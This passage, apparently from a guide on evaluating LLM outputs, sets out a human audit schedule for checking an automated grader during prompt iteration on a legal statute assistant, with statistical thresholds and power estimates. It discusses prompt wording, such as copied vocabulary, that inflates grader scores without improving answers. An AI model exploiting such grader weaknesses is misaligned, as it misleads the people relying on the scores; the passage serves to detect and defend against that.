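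Random selection also protects the estimate when all the graders fail on the same cases. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines graders' scores with human labels on a random 5 to 15% of cases. Its intervals stay valid no matter how often a team looks at them or when it stops. They remained valid in a test where all the graders failed on the same 8% of cases, though bad graders made them wider.

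### An audit schedule for the statute assistant

The statute team plans fifteen prompt versions and iterates on 200 questions. If it has a pool as large as the 876 fire-safety questions, it can set aside 320 others for audits. At three minutes per answer, a workable schedule is:

| When | What the team checks | Lawyers' time | Result that stops the iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first change | One lawyer rates 100 answers from the starting prompt, and a second lawyer rates 50 of them | 7.5 hours | The grader agrees with the lawyers much less than they agree with each other |
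| Every version | Fixed rules and three planted questions | None | The assistant gives a planted answer, or the grader's replies lack scores |
| Every week and after any model update | The grader marks the 100 rated answers again | None | More than 5 marks change |
| After versions 5 and 10 | A lawyer rates the starting and current prompts' answers to 60 fresh random questions, and to 20 questions that the grader newly passes | 8 hours each time | The grader's gain exceeds the lawyer's by more than 12 points on the 60 questions |
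| After version 15 | A lawyer rates the first and final prompts' answers to 200 fresh questions | 20 hours | The lawyer finds no clear gain, so the team keeps the starting prompt |

This takes about 44 hours, compared with 150 for rating every answer to every version. The lawyer rates all the answers blind. The averages exclude the 20 newly passed questions, but these show where the grader's reported gain comes from. If the lawyer rates the new answer above the old one on fewer than half of them, somebody should check the prompt for wording that raises the grader's scores without improving the answers.

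The 12-point limit is two standard errors of the gap between the grader's gain and the lawyer's. In the fire-safety data, the difference between human and grader marks had a variance of 0.107. If the errors on two answers to the same question are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.107/60} \approx 6$ points. Suppose the grader passes 38 of the starting prompt's 60 answers and 49 of the current prompt's, while the lawyer accepts 43 and 45. The grader's gain is 18 points and the lawyer's is 3. The 15-point gap exceeds the limit, so the team should stop, return to the last version that passed an audit, and find out what the grader is rewarding before continuing.

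With two interim audits, a grader whose errors haven't changed would trigger a false alarm about one time in twenty. An audit of 60 questions has an 80% chance of catching an inflated gain only if the inflation is 17 points or more. It would catch a trick like the copied vocabulary but miss a bias of 4 points. Twenty teams that share a grader could find a bias that small by pooling their audits' 1,200 pairs of answers, which would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points. The pooled average could still hide a larger bias that affects only one team.
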